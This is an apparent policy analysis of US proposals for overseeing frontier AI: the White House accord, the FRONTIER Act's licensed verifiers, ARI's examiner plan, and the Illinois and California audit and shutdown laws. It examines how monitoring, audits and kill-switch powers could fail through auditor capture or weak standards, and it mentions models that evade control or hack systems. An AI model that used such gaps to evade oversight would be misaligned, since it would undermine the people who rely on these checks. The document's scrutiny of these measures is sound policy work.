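A good law could combine parts of these proposals. Gottheimer and Lawler's deadline would protect developers from indefinite delay, and the Senate draft's right to sue would let them challenge a bad decision. The law could also give officials a short-term emergency power to address dangers that appear after release, which would expire unless a judge extended it. The hardest part would still be publishing a standard for when a model is too dangerous, and none of the four proposals has a good one.

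### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies took a much weaker approach by signing a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Amodei for Anthropic, along with executives from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

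Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

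The outside auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. That test doesn't cover whether the controls are strong enough, so a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would pass if it stopped half of them. Jensen Farms' auditors made a similar mistake when they gave the farm high marks for meeting a standard that had a serious gap.

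The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no test methods. It doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and it puts no agency in charge. It also doesn't say what the board committee should do if an auditor finds something serious. The accord doesn't require any particular assurance level, so three weeks of queries to a chatbot could count as the promised audit.

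The accord still has some value. Companies that have publicly promised outside audits will find it harder to argue that such audits are impossible, and the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. A legislature could start from those layers and decide who chooses the auditors, what they must be able to see, and which findings stop a release.

On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. He also asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The definition could matter much more than the name if Congress later uses it to decide which models a law covers.

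### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of the bills in the table. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought only the Senate draft had a chance before 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to pass a licensing law that Trump vetoed.

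Some Republicans may agree to that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules, and Lawler has already backed mandatory reviews. But the parties still disagree about state laws. Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would override some of them, which most Democrats have resisted. A larger majority gives Democrats less reason to concede.

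Newer proposals would add other powers to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, whereas a licence would apply earlier. Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat, reportedly wants to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for a government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

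The Democrats have not decided who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

The government's main rules for reviewing new models are the June order and the unpublished August framework. Neither lets officials refuse a release, but nothing in either stops the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

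## Licensing the auditors: the FRONTIER Act and the laws of Illinois and California

The FRONTIER Act would require a licence for organisations that judge AI developers' safeguards, but not for the developers themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant and revoke their licences. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory from 2028, and California is setting up its own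 register of auditors.

### Three tiers, sorted by money

A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The company's tier then depends on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates' revenue and spending.

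| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
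| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Harrow sells a popular chatbot. It has taken in $40 billion over three years and spent $60 billion on AI, so it is very large. Pell makes programming tools. It has revenue of $300 million and AI spending of $2 billion, so it is large. Orrery has no product. It has raised $12 billion from investors, spent $11 billion of that, and earned $20 million from consulting.

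Orrery is only a frontier developer, because a company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. It has spent more than five times as much as Pell but needs no safety framework and no auditor. If it never releases its model, it doesn't have to publish a model report either. The government could still order Orrery to stop using a dangerous model, but would probably hear about the danger only if Orrery reported an incident or an employee talked.

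This is a serious gap, since a company that wants to build a very powerful system before selling anything would be in the same position as Orrery. Congress could close it by dropping the revenue test. Anthropic's June framework avoids the problem by covering companies that exceed either a revenue or a spending threshold.

Revenue from any business counts, not just AI. If a supermarket chain took over Orrery, Orrery would probably move to the top tier immediately, even if its model and staff stayed the same. This isn't certain, because the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might exclude a parent that owns the company directly, though this is presumably a drafting mistake.

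### Why sort companies instead of models?

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argues that tying the rules to large investments in AI lets smaller companies spend their time building things. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who suggested using a company's spending as the trigger in a 2025 Carnegie paper, argue that a rule about one model can miss many of the dangers, because they depend on how a company behaves across all its models, including how well it guards its weights and what it lets its own engineers do.

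That is a good reason to audit companies as a whole, but a weaker reason to think that rich companies are the dangerous ones. A company with a tenth of Harrow's budget can match Harrow's present abilities a few years later, and may have a much smaller security team.

The tiers also put some burden on growing companies. A company that becomes large after the law's first year gets 90 days to write a framework, register and hire an auditor. It can easily afford the fee, but finding a competent auditor in time could be much harder, since older companies will have booked most of them.

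### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The power to raise them is useful because analysts expect the number of models exceeding 10²⁶ operations to grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best capture the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency often calls for lower thresholds, because models below the current ones come to match those now above them. An Under Secretary who decided that such models were still dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law. A power to raise or lower the thresholds, with public reasons and a right to object, would be more sensible.

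### Following the framework, and having a good one

The bill provides for two kinds of examination. An auditor checks each year whether Pell has followed its own safety framework. Harrow needs that audit and also needs an IVO to judge whether its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

Suppose both frameworks say that staff will test each model's hacking skills and add safeguards if the model solves more than 80 per cent of a set of problems. A model solves 78 per cent, so the company releases it without the added safeguards. A compliance auditor could confirm that staff ran the test, scored it correctly and followed the rule. An IVO would have to ask whether 80 per cent was a sensible cut-off, whether the problems were hard enough and whether the score reflected the model's full ability.

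The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for all frameworks, so Pell wouldn't have full control over its own. A compliance audit would be a meaningful check if those requirements were demanding, but if they only listed topics to cover, Pell could write a weak framework and pass every year.

Neither the developer nor its compliance auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

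### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophe?

An IVO would judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

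Weighing benefits sounds reasonable, but a very useful model could be allowed to be very dangerous. Suppose Harrow's model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the IVO values a life at $10 million, the expected harm is

0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million = $1 billion a year.

The model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance of the attack were 40 per cent, a risk hardly anyone would accept, because the expected harm would be $40 billion.

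Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but a risky medicine might cure the patient who takes it, while an AI-assisted attack could kill people who have never used the model.

The definition also gives Harrow no reason to go beyond the break-even point. If a $1 million filter would halve the chance of the attack, a British nuclear regulator would expect an operator in Harrow's position to fit it. But the benefits already outweigh the risk without the filter, so under the bill an IVO could call Harrow's safeguards acceptable without it.

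An IVO would also need an estimate of a model's benefits. Its staff will mostly be experts in testing models, not in forecasting their economic effects, so they would probably rely on the developer's figures. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a new model's benefits or only its improvement on the model it replaces, and for a modest upgrade the two could differ enormously. Setting a maximum risk that no benefit could justify would fix the worst of these problems.

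### Getting a licence to verify, and losing it

An organisation that wants to be an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan must describe its tests and methods, how it will prescribe and check fixes, how its methods will keep up with new technology, which subcontractors it will use and how well qualified its staff are. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. The second finding is very demanding if read strictly, because no one can establish much about how a model will behave in new situations.

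The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

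Revocation for failure is the most attractive idea in the bill, because it penalises an IVO for being wrong, even if its paperwork was perfect. But an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make the important ones hard to find. Catastrophes are also too rare to show which IVOs are careless. If a careless IVO has two clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that neither will have one in five years, leaving the IVO with a spotless record.

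The bill lets the Under Secretary use extra assessments at any time, without waiting for a disaster, to reproduce an IVO's findings. If these were routine and random, as in Gujarat, they would catch careless work much sooner, but the bill leaves it to the Under Secretary whether to use them that way.

Victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations under the rules would not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small nonprofit could pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe. But with so little risk of a lawsuit, nearly all the pressure on an IVO to be careful has to come from the threat of losing its licence.

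### After a bad report

An IVO would report to Harrow and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Its reports would also cover Harrow's internal use of its models, which many proposals leave out. Harrow would have 14 days to reply with what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, Harrow would send the result to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

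Harrow can release the model even if its plan is inadequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misleading the government, but no express fine for rejecting an IVO's advice. The Under Secretary might be able to respond by tightening the minimum requirements for frameworks, but writing new regulations takes months.

Even Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and applauded the bill, calls this a priority for improvement. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A simple way would be to forbid the release of a new model while its IVO's last opinion was negative, with a quick appeal to the Under Secretary. That would come close to licensing the model as well as the verifier.

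An IVO that finds an imminent danger must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model, including Orrery's.

The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide the case. The government must justify the order and show the developer the information behind it. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only on new findings.

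This is much fairer than the letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. But the hearing officer works for the Secretary, and no court can review a provisional order unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case. The judge could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

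An order would still apply after the model was changed. It would also cover new models trained substantially on the banned model's answers, so a developer couldn't avoid it by copying the model's abilities into one with another name. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have blocked the Fable letter, but the letter cited national security, and officials could have said they were worried about something short of catastrophe.

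### Competing verifiers

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants Congress to set one public standard and let licensed organisations compete to find better ways of checking whether AI systems meet it. Officials would still have the difficult job of judging these organisations, but they wouldn't have to invent every test themselves.

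In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed a related system in which developers could voluntarily seek certification from private bodies under government oversight and would receive protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. The FRONTIER Act is less favorable to developers because the largest must take part and the legal protection goes to the verifier. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on California's law.

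Competition improves a product when customers want a better one, but Harrow may want a fast, polite IVO that seldom finds anything. Since Harrow chooses its IVO, IVOs could end up competing to be easy to work with. The threat of revocation discourages this, but revocation might never come, while losing a client would hurt an IVO immediately.

The market would also be tiny. If there were six very large developers and three IVOs, each with two clients, an IVO that annoyed one client could lose half its income. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR described something similar to California senators, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues.

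The duty to hire an IVO could begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client, even if it was still the only one. That IVO could charge what it liked, and the government would hesitate to revoke the only licence. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the size and independence of this market, which would at least reveal the problem.

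### Government examiners first

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government examiners because it believes no healthy market of verifiers exists. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers any developer that has started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The proposal has no revenue test, so it would cover Orrery.

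In the first phase of ARI's plan, government teams conduct all examinations. Some test the models while others study each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. In the second phase, an accredited IVO of the developer's choice examines the same developer alongside the government. In the third, the developer picks one IVO for each type of risk and the government assigns another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would keep doing some examinations throughout so that its staff kept the skills to check everyone else.

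IVOs would only check compliance. The government would always judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, because ARI regards that as a question of public policy. The FRONTIER Act instead licenses private bodies to judge adequacy and leaves compliance checks to auditors who need no licence.

ARI also has better protection against capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the companies it watches. Developers would pay their fees through a fund that the regulator runs. No IVO could get more than a set share of its income from any one developer, and examiners would rotate. An IVO could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would lose it as the public came to depend on the IVO's work.

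Staffing is the hard part. ARI lists five types of risk, from weapons to loss of control. With six developers and two examiners for each risk, the third phase would need 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 examinations in every cycle. The first phase needs only half as many, but officials would have to do all 30. ARI asks for dedicated money and special hiring powers, without which the first phase would have hardly any inspectors.

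ARI would also pause further development or deployment while anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. Such a pause is closer to licensing than anything in the FRONTIER Act, and it needs a time limit, or a stubborn examiner could block a harmless model for months. In emergencies, ARI's proposal is easier on developers than the House bill, because an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

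If Congress had to choose today, ARI's order of events would be safer, because it doesn't depend on an industry that may never appear. Its division of labour is more debatable. A good private verifier may well understand a new model better than any official, so the government could let the verifier advise on adequacy but make the decision itself.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Mondaq describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and offer their models to people in Illinois.

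The auditor examines the risks of the company's models and what the company does about them. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company publishes a short summary within 30 days of getting the report, and gives the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general on request. The attorney general can seek fines for violations, but Mondaq mentions no power to stop a model after a bad audit.

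The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditing has many such standards, but frontier AI has very few, so two honest auditors could do quite different amounts of work. Illinois doesn't set an assurance level or license the auditor. OpenAI endorsed the law and called it one of the strongest in the country, which is some evidence that a large developer can tolerate it.

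Orrery would not need an audit in Illinois either, because it has almost no revenue. Neither would Pell. By contrast, a company with revenue of $600 million a year that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but would be below the federal bill's large tier.

### California registers the auditors

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and requires the larger ones to publish safety frameworks. Ziosi describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims, and concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating those claims. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to build that system, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

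AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors in California. From 1 January 2029, auditors must be on it before they can sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq. They must describe their services and procedures, keep reports for ten years, and turn down work where an interest would likely impair their judgement. They can't assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months.

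This resembles the registration of a food factory. The state knows who is auditing and can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but auditors don't have to prove any skill with frontier models to get on the list.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade for auditors that demonstrate expertise in AI risks. They are called IVOs, as in the federal bill, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it. A developer might buy an audit solely to help defend against such lawsuits, and would then prefer a favorable one.

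Nine days later Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. Under the order, officials and outside experts are also to consider placing IVOs inside laboratories and requiring a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut a model down. The order came after the agents' attacks of 2026. Before those attacks, in 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

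### The plan of 18 November

The recommendations go much further than the laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical skill.

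CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. That would fix the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's market. They also recommend funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The service may be worthwhile, but a surcharge that grows with the cost of an audit gives developers another reason to argue for cheaper audits.

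State officials could order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days.

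California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that the state would cap how much computing power a company could devote to having AI do AI research. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as research, as they would under ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI, but mistakes would have milder consequences under a cap. If officials wrongly counted a programmer's chatbot as a research system, the company would use a little of its computing allowance, whereas under the ban it would be committing a crime.

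The plan requires tests at every stage, but the governor's summary includes no requirement that a developer pass one stage's tests before starting the next stage. The plan combines compulsory inspection with a power to intervene, which is weaker than requiring a licence for the model.

Newsom wants the legislature to act before he leaves office. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has already drafted a bill. Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if they don't finish in time, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

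### What Congress could undo

The federal FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Act would almost certainly preempt the Illinois audits and any future California duty to hire an IVO.

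California's two September laws have a better chance of remaining in force under the federal bill. AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers, and SB 813 is voluntary, so neither clearly obligates developers. The register would also remain useful, because the federal bill lets states keep laws on subjects such as protecting children, and companies may need audits under those laws.

It is less clear what would happen to a Californian shutdown power or a cap on automated research, because neither is plainly disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The bill's rule that only the Secretary of Commerce may stop a model for imminent catastrophic risk binds federal officials, not states. But a developer would surely argue in court that a state order conflicts with the federal system, and might win.

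The preemption clause has no delayed start, so its timing could matter as much as its scope. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027. States would have to stop enforcing the affected rules that day, but developers wouldn't need a federal framework or compliance audit until March 2028. If the Under Secretary took six months to write the rules for IVOs and three more to license the first one, the largest developers could wait until about December 2028 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

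ARI would override much less state law. A developer that met a federal rule would be excused from a state rule only if the federal one covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could always demand more. Developers would have to track several sets of rules, the patchwork Obernolte and Trahan want to prevent, but a weaker federal rule couldn't replace Illinois's audits.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes before then. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, has heard that preemption is very unlikely before January and thinks a court challenge is the bigger threat to the state's rules.
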